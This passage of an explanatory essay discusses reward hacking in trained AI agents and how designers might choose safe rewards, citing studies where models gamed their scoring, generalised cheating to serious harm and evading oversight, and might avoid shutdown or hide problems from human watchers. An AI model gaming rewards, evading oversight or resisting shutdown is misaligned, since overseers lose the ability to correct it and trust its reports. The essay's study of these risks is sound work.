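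The cheating also spread less than one might expect. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first trick they thought of and stopped, even when looking further would have brought more reward. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and perhaps a slight preference for using them, but no general drive to get reward. This fits Turner's view, although nearly all the training tasks were in software engineering, and longer or better training might have changed the result.

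Other evidence suggests that cheating can spread further. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on fairly harmless cheating also cheated when this required serious harm and evading oversight. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed driven mainly to learn how they were scored.

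### Choosing a reward for safety

The emergence claim also gives some reason for hope, because if many rewards produce much the same abilities, designers don't have to use a dangerous one to get a capable agent. Suppose 90 out of 100 possible rewards would make the robot a skilled housekeeper, and four of those 90 are safe. The owner can choose one of the four and lose little or no ability. If only one reward would work, the owner would have to hope it was safe.

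This requires the owner to recognise the safe rewards, which may be difficult for the reasons Marklund and colleagues give. The safe rewards must also be demanding enough. A reward for standing still in an empty kitchen is safe, but the robot would learn almost nothing from it.

A reward is more likely to require intelligence if it depends on distant consequences and on many parts of the environment, but these features also give an agent more reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Designers may therefore be fairly free to choose what a reward is about, but less free to choose how far ahead it makes the agent look. The worm experiments also suggest that a small change to the reward can greatly affect a limited learner's performance.

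Byrnes is cautiously hopeful that a suitable reward exists, because people can be both brilliant scientists and kind. He attributes much of this kindness to innate rewards for things like empathy and following social norms. Nobody yet understands these rewards well enough to program them.

Commercial pressure might also help. A commenter on Byrnes's essay asked whether developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway, since an agent that games its reward isn't much use. Byrnes answered that developers can train away flagrant lying and cheating with ordinary feedback, because they can see it happening. That would improve products but would not solve the problem of an agent that hides what it is doing.

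Designers can also combine the two kinds of reward. They could reward the outcomes they want and penalize particular actions, such as locking the children out of the kitchen. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually rule out any one failure after identifying it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Designers could still add penalties as people watched the robot and noticed new problems, as long as the robot wasn't yet capable enough to hide them.
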